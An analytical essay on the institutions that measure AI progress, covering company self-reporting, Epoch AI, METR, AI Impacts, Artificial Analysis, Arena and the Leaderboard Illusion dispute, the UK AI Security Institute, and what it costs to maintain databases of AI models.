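The main objection to studying AI progress at a company is that the company is studying its own product and can stop whenever it likes. It may publish figures only when they help to attract customers or support a policy. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published its September figures as its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The figures may well be right, but they also supported his argument. OpenAI's economic research has already led to a dispute over whether the company holds back unwelcome findings.

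The companies have a reasonable reply to concerns about bias. They have published unflattering results, including high failure rates, staff complaints and, in Google's case, no significant speed-up. OpenAI also describes some of its methods and uses outside tools. It sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's classification of research tasks, and its November report has a section on "OpenAI ECI", apparently its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Shared tools make it easier to compare companies, though outsiders still can't verify what each company puts into them.

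OpenAI says that it plans to keep reporting and that the law should require it and other companies to do so. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) had already called on the leading labs to share standards and findings. The second report came about ten weeks after the first, which is a good start. But OpenAI also says that its approach will change as its methods improve, and that it has to protect security and proprietary information. It can therefore replace any particular measure, which would make the trend less useful unless somebody else kept measuring the same thing.

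Companies sometimes abandon public projects, as Meta did with Papers with Code, a widely used record of benchmark results. When OpenAI stopped updating "AI and Compute", outsiders could rebuild the series from published papers. But if Anthropic ended the Economic Index, or OpenAI stopped reporting how often its agents succeed, nobody outside could continue either series, because the conversations and work records behind them belong to the companies.

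## The case for independent nonprofits

A nonprofit that measures AI progress has no model to sell, and its researchers don't need journal articles to keep their jobs. Its supporters argue that it can therefore do work that companies have little reason to publish and academics get little credit for.

Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he led policy research and later advised executives. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published in October 2024, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its researchers' work from so many angles, that he couldn't publish on every subject he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write the company's policy, but they had become too much for him. He also found it hard to be impartial about his own employer, and knew that outsiders discounted what he said because of where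 he worked.

Assessing and forecasting AI progress was the first research topic on Brundage's list. He admired some of the existing work but thought it was "skewed in various ways by different incentives (including both commercial and academic ones)", and he saw a "huge opportunity" for nonprofits. He also wanted governments to act faster. People often dismissed the industry's warnings about rapid progress as hype, and the same warnings might persuade more of them if they came from someone without a commercial interest in AI.

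In 2024, Brundage expected to lose some inside information by leaving, but thought the companies' internal models were not far ahead of those the public could use. OpenAI's recent reports on its own research cover models it hasn't released, so a researcher who leaves today probably loses more than Brundage expected to.

Filan asked Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, whether the organisation might understand AI trends better than the companies do, since amateurs who work hard at forecasting can do about as well as intelligence analysts with classified information. Sevilla partly agreed, saying "we are focused on the forest, whereas companies are just focused on the trees". But he had also told Filan that companies already know much of what Epoch AI finds. If so, the better argument for Epoch AI is that it shares its findings with everyone else, including governments deciding on compute thresholds,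 which can't use estimates that stay inside a company like Google.

### How Epoch AI grew

Sevilla began a PhD in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and was surprised to find nobody systematically tracking the field's trends. He knew of little beyond OpenAI's "AI and Compute", which was two years old. Stuck at home during the pandemic, he and his friend Pablo Villalobos spent their spare hours going through hundreds of papers and recording how much computing power and data each model had used (Henshall, 2024, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*).

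The job was too big for two people, so Sevilla paused his PhD and called for volunteers. In early 2022 the group published its study of the training compute of more than 100 models and released the data. That April they met at a retreat, decided to form an organisation and chose its name with the help of a Twitter poll.

Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* names seven founders and offers salaries of $60,000 to $80,000. Rethink Priorities, an established research nonprofit, acted as the new group's fiscal sponsor, which meant it received grants for the group and handled its administration. The first large grant, $1.96 million, came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. According to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, the group soon had 13 staff, many part-time, who did the work of nine full-time people.

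Epoch AI left its sponsor in early 2025 and became an independent charity with its own board. Epoch AI (2026) reports that it had 21 full-time staff that year, raised $10.3 million and spent $5 million. It published 38 short data analyses, 40 newsletter issues, and 14 reports and papers, and completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations.

Epoch AI is now growing much faster. It plans to go from about 30 people to about 70 in six to eight months, according to its job advertisement *Head of People*. It spent roughly $240,000 per full-time employee in 2025, so at that rate 70 people would cost about $17 million a year. Coefficient Giving's latest general grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, would cover about 16 months of that.

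Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page shows ten publications in the 20 days to 18 November 2026. One estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. For another, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. A developer could run the same test, but readers would suspect it of choosing tasks that suited its own model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, introduce a dataset on chip imports, which shows that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

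### What Epoch AI tries not to be

Sevilla writes in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the institute is not an AI developer, a policy think tank or an incubator for new companies.

Some of Epoch AI's work may help AI developers, including its research on how models improve with scale and FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned. Epoch AI accepts such projects if their main purpose is to improve public understanding. Its staff disagree about whether faster AI progress would be good for the world, and the institute takes no position.

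Epoch AI also makes no policy recommendations. Sevilla gives the example of a law that applies above a compute threshold. Epoch AI might estimate how many developers the law would cover, and point out that the government would have to raise the threshold to keep that number small. This is close to advice, but the government still has to decide whether it wants the number to be small.

The third exclusion exists because several employees have left to start their own organisations, with very different ideas about what to do about AI. Sevilla thinks this is natural but not Epoch AI's purpose.

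Epoch AI sells its expertise. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends the profit mainly on public data and reports. Some clients get a private report while the data collected for it become public, as happened with a study of compute trends for ARIA, a British government research agency. In 2025 Epoch AI was also considering testing companies' models before release. Sevilla liked the idea of working more closely with the companies but worried that confidentiality agreements would stop Epoch AI from sharing what it learned.

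### METR and the time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It started as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led the team. It tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and became a separate organisation in late 2023.

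METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Its researchers assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each takes a skilled person, in most cases by timing people at work. They then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a one-hour horizon and succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks. Then b is about 0.86, and the curve predicts that it will succeed at 20% of five-hour tasks. A model can therefore sometimes complete tasks much longer than its horizon.

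The time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour.

This kind of measurement gets more expensive as models improve, because somebody has to time people on longer tasks. To time three people on each of 100 tasks that take 40 hours, METR would have to pay for 12,000 hours of skilled work, about six years of one person's time. Few university groups could organise that. An AI company could easily pay for it, but it would be choosing the test for its own product.

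METR stays outside the companies for this reason. It argues that the world needs early warnings backed by evidence, and independent institutions to check what developers are doing about the risks. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it relies on companies for access to their models, including a lot of free use. If METR's 25 listed technical staff used AI as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher did in October, their combined use would cost $60,000 a day at list prices.

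An outside organisation can sometimes get inside access too. *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as employees, and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. Readers may still not see everything, as the redactions in METR's November assessment showed.

### AI Impacts

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, is older than either organisation and much less active. Sevilla told Filan that AI Impacts relies more than Epoch AI does on surveys and on comparisons with other technologies. Its main product is a survey of AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it asked nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so readers can see how expectations change.

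Researchers' forecasts can change a lot between surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so a large shift is not surprising. But when the survey asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions sound almost the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart, so the survey is better at showing the direction of opinion than at predicting when anything will happen. The latest edition is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title adds "sooner than we thought".

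AI Impacts' finances have been much less secure than Epoch AI's. Stewart and Grace (2022) thanked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for $546,000, and Open Philanthropy for $364,893 that had supported AI Impacts for three months. If Open Philanthropy's grant matched the organisation's costs over that period, Tallinn's would last about four and a half months. AI Impacts had also expected the FTX Future Fund to pay for its 2022 survey, but never received the money. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that backed the fund, had collapsed in November 2022.

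AI Impacts now describes itself as a research project, and most of its work from before 2023 is on a reference wiki. It posted nothing on its blog between December 2024 and the end of October 2025. It still runs surveys, but it no longer publishes research as steadily as Epoch AI does.

### Focused research organisations

Scientists in other fields have proposed a type of nonprofit for projects that need too much coordinated engineering for one academic laboratory and offer too little profit for a company. Adam Marblestone and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2022, called it a focused research organisation. It is run like a start-up, with a full-time team, a fixed budget and about five years to make something that many researchers can use, such as a dataset or an instrument. At the end, the team closes, hands over what it has made, or turns it into a new company or nonprofit.

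With the deadline, donors know what they are committing to and the team has a reason to finish. At Epoch AI's 2025 cost per employee, a team of 20 would cost about $24 million over five years.

Epoch AI fits much of this description. It employs full-time researchers and engineers, and its databases are a public good. The original project, a dataset of more than 100 models, would have suited a focused research organisation. But Epoch AI has no end date, sells advice and, according to Sevilla, changes its priorities fairly often. If its founders had set a five-year limit, they would be preparing to close in April 2027, but they are planning to more than double their staff.

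METR's time-horizon study was also a good fit, with a defined goal and a method that others could use. The rest of METR's work is harder to finish, because it wants to warn people about dangerous capabilities for as long as developers keep building stronger models. Its assessments of particular companies also depend on access that those companies can withdraw. And it can't release all its tests, because a test loses its value once developers have trained their models on the answers.

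A fixed five-year term works well for building a dataset or a method, but not for maintaining it, because somebody else would have to take over and fund the upkeep when the term ends.

### Objections to nonprofits

Critics of nonprofits worry first about how few donors they have. Coefficient Giving provides most of Epoch AI's donations. A nonprofit with one main donor could lose most of its income if that donor stopped giving, or could avoid findings that the donor would dislike. The donors' own wealth may also depend on AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links the next wave of money for AI safety to two stock-market listings. If new donors got rich from AI companies, nonprofits would be studying the industry with money made from it.

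The nonprofits address concerns about their independence with rules and disclosure. Epoch AI's *Funders* page names donors of $70,000 or more and most large clients. When choosing whom to work with, Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. When Brundage left OpenAI, the company offered his next project money, free use of its models and early access, with no review before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because even on those terms the support might make his work less independent, or make it look that way.

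Another objection is that these organisations share people and funders. Ajeya Cotra is on Epoch AI's board and METR's technical staff. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists Jean-Stanislas Denain as a senior researcher and Brundage as an adviser, and METR also lists Denain. Tom Davidson, another Epoch AI board member, worked at Open Philanthropy when he advised Epoch AI at its launch. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn supported AI Impacts, has also helped fund Epoch AI and METR.

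Luke Muehlhauser, who manages Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, says the funder often uses figures from Epoch AI's reports in its analysis of when advanced AI will arrive. That analysis then guides its grants. If Epoch AI made an error, Coefficient Giving, its main donor, might build the error into its own plans, and the people best placed to notice would share many of the same assumptions.

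Epoch AI replies that its staff disagree. In 2024, their personal predictions of when AI would change society as much as the industrial revolution ranged from a decade to a century away. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI says that all camps in Washington trust Epoch AI, but her statement is one of several testimonials that Epoch AI chose. The range of predictions is better evidence, though people who disagree about timing can still agree too easily about which questions to ask.

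Finally, nonprofits publish much of their work without formal outside review. Short analyses and newsletters made up most of Epoch AI's written output in 2025, and it published 30% fewer reports and papers than the year before. Epoch AI says it publishes its data and explains its methods, so anyone can check them. It also holds some work back. In 2024 Sevilla told Filan that the institute already had an economic model of AI's effects running internally, but hadn't vetted it thoroughly enough to release it. Epoch AI published the model, called GATE, in 2025.

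Nonprofits can also submit work to journals, but publication can take years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025, two years after the researchers responded. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models grows fivefold each year, which would mean 25-fold growth over those two years.

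## The case for commercial data firms and government institutes

A commercial firm can charge the people who use its data, and a government can pay for data from taxes. A nonprofit has to persuade donors to pay for data that everyone else gets free. Firms and government institutes already produce widely used measurements of AI.

### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis benchmarks AI models and agents, and compares the cloud services and chips that run them. Much of this work is free on its website. According to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, the firm typically aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release.

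Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter and gave non-subscribers a shortened version of its quarterly report on the industry. At that price, about 420 subscribers would cover all of Epoch AI's 2025 spending.

Some of the companies the firm ranks are also its customers. In its 2025 report, the firm invites readers to join "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises" as subscribers and offers developers help with launching a model, including "independent validation". According to Summify's summary of an interview about the business, AI companies also pay for private benchmarking. The firm has a rule that providers can't pay for results, changes to its methods or a place on the website. This rules out the crudest kind of influence, but the firm still depends on developers choosing to buy its help with launches. Readers could better judge how much this matters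 if they knew which of the ranked companies pay the firm, and how much.

The income does help the firm test each new model as it comes out. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* notes that academic labs and start-ups struggle to afford such testing.

### Arena

Arena ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena then fits a score to each model so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one beats the other:

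chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win 64% of the time.

The ranking started in 2023 as a student project at UC Berkeley, and grants and donations paid for it at first. It became a company, then called LMArena, in April 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Investors put in $100 million that May at a valuation of $600 million. They added $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion (Bort, 2026, *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*). The company shortened its name to Arena later that month. In October 2026 it announced another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). The University of California, where the project began, has a stake in the company because its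 investment fund co-led the first two rounds.

Arena started selling evaluations in September 2025. AI developers and other businesses pay for detailed results from its users' votes, with samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $30 million in January 2026. By June it had passed $100 million, according to its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. At that rate, Arena takes in as much every 18 days as Epoch AI spent in all of 2025. But Constantin points out that customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly if a few large developers ordered fewer tests.

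### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) that Arena favoured a few large developers. They had records of about 2 million votes and studied 243 models from 42 providers. They also scraped 5,800 contests from the site to find unreleased models that developers were testing under code names. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. The team disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

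"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly found that a developer could privately test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, release the one that did best and leave the other scores unpublished. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The paper found no private models from academic labs.

Picking the best of several scores raises the result even if the variants are equally good. If the scores scatter around their average with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 will typically be about 1.5σ above the average, and the best of 27 about 2σ above it. The size of the advantage therefore depends on σ. In one part of their paper, Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, and in another at about 50 points for 20. The two figures can't both be right for the same σ, because testing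 more variants always increases the expected gain.

Arena replied that the researchers had chosen σ arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 52% of contests instead of 50%, and said this gain would fade as new votes came in.

A rough calculation suggests that Arena's estimate covers only the gain from luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high, close to Arena's 11. But developers test variants that differ from each other. If some really appeal more to Arena's voters, the gain from choosing among them can be much larger, and new votes won't remove it.

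Singh and colleagues tested two pairs of models on Arena's live site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine between them. Arena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. The margins for the different versions also overlap. The experiment therefore shows that private testing could move a model several places, but it is too small to show how far a model usually moves.

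Arena also argued that a lasting gain means a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is true only if Arena's voters reward the qualities that matter elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena users' requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the added data helped little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests judged by an AI, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. That is a fair objection to the numbers, but we would still expect a large gain on Arena-like requests and a small one elsewhere if developers could train for the leaderboard.

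The two sides agree more than they seem to about who gets the data. Developers that connect their own models to Arena receive the requests users send to them, so developers whose models appear more often get more data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Arena accused them of undercounting open models, which it put at 40.9%. But their paper gives 29.7% for models with downloadable weights and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, or 38.6% together. The two sides disagree about whether the split is fair. Arena shows the best models more often because users prefer them, and the best models tend to come from the largest companies.

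They also disagreed about whether Arena had hidden its policy. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the project, had publicly described how it tested an unreleased model and shared the result privately. A later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, stated that every provider could test several variants. So private testing was public knowledge, but smaller developers could easily have missed that they were allowed to enter ten models at once.

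Arena promised to mark retired models after Singh and colleagues found that 205 had quietly dropped out, while the official list of retired models had 47. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the resulting score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Meta's 27 variants would have triggered this rule, but Google's 10 would not.

Arena didn't accept the main recommendation, to publish every private score. The programmer Simon Willison thought its first response avoided this point. He argued that hiding the lower scores encourages developers to game the ranking and deprives people of useful evidence about how good the models are.

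Arena wasn't yet selling evaluations when Singh and colleagues collected their data, so payments from customers can't explain what the study found. Arena needed developers to supply models, and the largest developers had the most to supply. A nonprofit leaderboard would have the same problem. Now that developers also pay Arena, it has a second reason to keep them happy.

### What customers pay for

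Customers give commercial data firms an incentive to keep their data current, which academic credit does not give researchers. A subscriber who finds last quarter's prices in this quarter's report can cancel, so the firm has to pay someone to update the prices.

But customers mostly pay for information that helps them choose or sell a model now. Few would pay to correct the training compute figure for an image classifier from 2012, although researchers need such figures to measure long-run growth. A firm will probably maintain its current data more carefully than its historical data.

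A firm also needs to keep something back to sell. LMArena promised in May 2025 to stay open to everyone, and its rankings are still free, but it now publishes data for a smaller share of votes. By April 2025, users had cast more than 3 million votes, and the public could download records of about 2 million contests, including 100,000 with the conversations attached. In January 2026, LMArena reported 50 million more votes since May and 145,000 newly published records. That is more than the 100,000 full records the academic project had released, but only 0.3% of the new votes, compared with about 3% before.

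In its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena invites anyone to audit the ranking with the published data and code. These data are only a sample of the votes, so an auditor can check that the method works but can't recompute the full ranking. Anyone repeating Singh and colleagues' study today would have a much smaller share of the votes, unless Arena released more.

Researchers can also apply to Arena for data. Its *Supporting Independent Research in AI Evaluation* offers up to $50,000 per project and gives some projects access to Arena's datasets under an agreement. The programme is open to tenure-track faculty at American institutions, so the Cohere researchers who led the best-known criticism of Arena would not qualify.

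A commercial firm could replace a nonprofit if it could make enough money from selling early access alone. It could sell each week's results immediately and publish the full data a year later, which would be soon enough for most research on trends. It would also have to maintain old records that no customer had asked for, and publish bad results for its largest customer as promptly as good ones. Neither Arena nor Artificial Analysis has promised all of this. A mixture of sales and donations, like Epoch AI's, may be more realistic.

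### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it doesn't have to sell anything. It describes itself as "a startup in government" with substantial funding and "priority access to top models". In 2023 the government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, roughly 25 times what Epoch AI spent in 2025.

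The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, according to the government factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025). It can therefore measure some abilities before most outsiders can try the model. It had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, but the public learned little from the early results. The institute had mainly shared them within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

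The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) was its first public account of how the abilities of AI systems were changing. It covers hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute combined its results to show general trends. This makes the report more useful for following the field than for comparing companies.

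The institute has good reasons to hold back some details. A full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would help criminals do the same, and companies might share less if the institute published everything it found. But outsiders can't recalculate a trend without the scores used to calculate it.

The government also has its own interest in the findings, though this doesn't make them wrong. The department that pays for the measurements wants Britain to benefit from AI and to look responsible. According to the factsheet, the institute's work gives the public "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development". Greenberg writes in *AI Security Institute Reveals Capabilities of Advanced AI* that when the report came out, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, linked it to economic growth and better public services.

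### What a statistics office has that the institute lacks

Governments have long had the same problem with figures for unemployment and prices. In Britain, the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 put the Office for National Statistics under a board that answers to Parliament instead of a minister. The board has a legal duty to safeguard statistics that serve the public good. Under its code of practice, senior statisticians decide what to publish and when, and they announce the dates in advance. The office can also compel businesses to answer some surveys under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947.

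The AI Security Institute has public money and expert staff, but it began without an act of Parliament to protect it. It sits inside a ministry, with no separate board answering to Parliament for what it publishes. The factsheet names the government as publisher of the trends report and gives no date for another. The institute's access to unreleased models, like METR's, began as a voluntary arrangement with the companies. The European Commission is in a stronger position because the AI Act now lets it inspect models.

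Legal protection doesn't always work. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, although she was partway through a four-year term. But the public could see what had happened, because the bureau publishes its jobs figures on a fixed schedule. If a minister delayed a report that had no set publication date, the public might never know.

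The institute could replace a nonprofit such as METR only if its director had the same control over publication as a senior statistician and companies let it publish scores for named models. To replace Epoch AI, it would also have to track computing power, prices and usage, which have little to do with its work on security. A statistics office might do that better, because it already surveys businesses and could ask AI companies for the usage totals they don't publish. But most of the leading developers are American, so a British office might get little more than figures for their British customers.

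## Who can keep a large dataset up to date

Tracking AI would involve the same routine work for a statistics office as for a nonprofit or a university. Staff have to find new models, decide which ones belong in the database, read what the developers published, estimate what they left out, and update old entries when better information appears. Epoch AI documents its routine in enough detail for us to estimate roughly what it costs.

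### From a new model to a published entry

Epoch AI runs an automated web search each week for newly released models, and staff add others they find themselves. Major models should be in the database within two weeks, but less prominent ones can take months, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page.

The dataset includes only models that are reliably documented, learn from data and have been trained. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, qualifies although it has no paper of its own. A theoretical work on neural-analog learning from the same period is excluded because it reports no trained model.

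Epoch AI's staff also decide which models are "notable", the label on which the AI Index bases its yearly counts. Some criteria are easy to check, such as 5,000 citations or a million monthly users. It is harder to decide whether a model was the best in the world at some task. Epoch AI accepts a benchmark as evidence if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also use discretion, so two careful people could produce slightly different lists.

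Then someone reads the paper and fills in the gaps. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work by single V100 chips but not the number format. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format, since a large company had trained the model in 2020, and assumed that the chips reached 30% of their peak speed:

2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.30 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

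Whoever makes the estimate records the reasoning in a notes field. For Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, the notes in Epoch AI's *Records* contain one estimate from the hardware (7.7 × 10^23 FLOP) and another from the sizes of the model and its training data (8.4 × 10^23). Anyone who doubts the entry can check these calculations instead of starting again.

A reviewer checks new submissions to Epoch AI's database before they are added. The *Epoch Database Guide*, last revised in February 2024, tells reviewers to compare a model with others from the same year and to spot-check a new contributor's work thoroughly, but not to redo every calculation. If somebody finds a mistake, they leave a comment with their reasoning and, ideally, a better figure. If nobody can supply one, the entry gets the label "Wrong" and disappears from the public list of notable models until someone can.

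The public file updates daily, and citation counts update monthly. The citation updates are automated, but Epoch AI had to switch to another service because Google Scholar stopped allowing automated queries, and staff still enter the counts that the new service lacks.

The database had 3,545 models on 13 June 2026 and has since grown to at least 3,731. Only 1,429 of those (38%) have a figure for training compute, and 15% have a training time. Many developers never disclosed enough for an estimate. Other models haven't been estimated yet, since staff often add a model first and calculate its compute later, according to Epoch AI's *Database updates* page.

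The documentation also has to be kept up to date. One page sets the citation threshold for notable models at 5,000 and another sets it at 1,000. "Frontier" models are the top 10 by training compute on one page and the top 5 on another. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) still gives the size of the database as "over two thousand" models. These are small slips, but a researcher comparing the number of notable models in two years needs to know whether the rule changed in between.

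### What the work costs

The following figures are only illustrative. Suppose staff add 600 models a year at three hours each, and recheck a fifth of the old entries at half an hour each. With 3,200 old entries, the work takes:

600 × 3 + (3,200 ÷ 5) × 0.5 = 1,800 + 320 = 2,120 hours

At 1,700 working hours a year, that is about 1.25 full-time jobs. At Epoch AI's 2025 spending per employee, it would cost about $300,000, or 6% of what the institute spent that year.

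Half an hour for a recheck is a guess, but a project in biology suggests it is reasonable. *A web-based platform for the annotation and analysis of NAR-published databases* (Friedrichs and Königs, 2023) describes a list of 2,246 biological databases in which two people check every entry at least once a year. They aim to check 20 to 40 entries on each day they work on it, which is 12 to 48 minutes per entry, depending on whether the target is for one person or both.

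Each year's new models become old entries that somebody has to recheck, so the rechecking grows even if the number of new models doesn't:

| Years from now | Old entries | Hours on new entries | Hours on rechecking | Share spent rechecking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 1,800 | 320 | 15% |
| 5 | 6,200 | 1,800 | 620 | 26% |
| 10 | 9,200 | 1,800 | 920 | 34% |
| 25 | 18,200 | 1,800 | 1,820 | 50% |

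The work grows slowly, by 60 hours a year. A team short of time will be tempted to skip rechecking altogether, because users notice a missing new model much sooner than a wrong figure for an old one.

The estimate leaves out the backlog of about 2,300 models with no compute figure. Filling in a third of them at three hours each would take another 2,300 hours, more than a year's upkeep. The estimate also covers only one dataset, and Epoch AI lists 14 others, on subjects such as data centres, chip sales and company finances.

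Producing benchmark results costs money for computing as well as staff. Epoch AI runs its own tests because developers test under different conditions. Anthropic reported 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Epoch AI got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. It runs most models that many times on this benchmark, which comes to 3,168 answers per model.

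If each answer uses 10,000 tokens at $15 per million, testing one model costs about $475, and testing 50 models a year costs about $24,000, much less than the staff cost of the model database. But if costs tripled each year, the lowest rate in the MIT price study, the same 50 tests would cost about $640,000 a year after three years, roughly twice the cost of the database staff. Epoch AI could run each model four times instead of 16, which would cut the bill by three-quarters but double the error from random variation between runs. It already relies on outside results for some benchmarks that would be "prohibitively expensive" for it to run.

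A university department could therefore maintain the list of models if it could fund one or two permanent salaries. But running every important benchmark on every new model would require a budget that grows each year.

### Papers with Code

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started Papers with Code in 2018 as an independent project. The site linked AI papers to their code and kept tables of the best results on each task, so a researcher could look up the leading method for a task such as detecting objects in photographs and download the code. Epoch AI also searched the site, among other sources, for models to add.

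Facebook, now Meta, bought the site in 2019. The manager responsible for the purchase, who also ran the team afterwards, commented as jeffreysmith on *Reviving Papers with Code* (nielz_r, 2026), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. The manager recalled how "frustratingly inefficient" AI research had been before the founders began organising it, and wrote that Meta had abandoned the original mission and "let the original community resource rot".

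The founders had other work at Meta by then. Both co-wrote the paper on Llama 2, the language model Meta released in July 2023. We don't know how they divided their time, but a company that builds AI models has an obvious reason to move good people from a free website to its next model.

Meta closed Papers with Code around 24 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*. CodeSOTA offers a replacement, so it has an interest in presenting the old service as dead, but its account of what survived is useful. The live tables and the interface that let other programs query them stopped working. Copies of the data on papers, datasets, methods and results remain on the code-sharing site GitHub. They are good enough for studying progress up to the closure but contain nothing later.

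The old web address of Papers with Code now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. One person in the Hacker News discussion had assumed that Hugging Face was the company that bought the site.

In 2026, Niels, an engineer on Hugging Face's open-source team who posts as nielz_r, launched a new version under the same name. AI agents read the papers and build the tables, and he checks their work himself. So far he has included only influential papers that he knows report leading results. Readers immediately asked for additions such as email alerts, a search by dataset and coverage of other sciences. Another programmer said "life got in the way" of a similar collection they had started.

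Meta closed Papers with Code because the site wasn't important to its business, not because of the expense. Even at $3 million a year, ten times our estimate for Epoch AI's database, the site would have been a negligible expense for a company that could afford to train Llama 3.1. OpenAI also let its "AI and Compute" series lapse, although it could easily have spared the few days of work a year needed to update it.

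### How long scientific databases last

AI datasets are too new for us to learn much from them about how datasets last over decades. Biologists have been putting databases online since the early 1990s, and many of those databases are now defunct.

*Longevity of Biological Databases* (Attwood, Agit and Ellis, 2015) followed 326 databases from a 1997 catalogue. After 18 years, 62.3% were dead and another 14% had stopped updating, which left fewer than one in four active. If the death rate was constant, about 5% of the remaining databases died each year. Most of the survivors were important to their institution's main work and had core institutional support. The databases that died tended to depend on temporary funding such as grants.

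In a newer check, Friedrichs and Königs found about 75% of 2,025 biological databases still online. This isn't directly comparable with the much lower share in the older study, because their list includes databases that were only a year or two old, while every database in the older study had had at least 18 years to fail. A database can also stay online for years after its owner stops updating it.

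*25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases* (Imker, 2018) offers a fairer comparison, with figures for older databases. Of 40 that began before the web or alongside it and later moved onto it, 18 (45%) were still available at the end of 2016. This is fairly close to the 38% that Attwood and colleagues found still running or archived.

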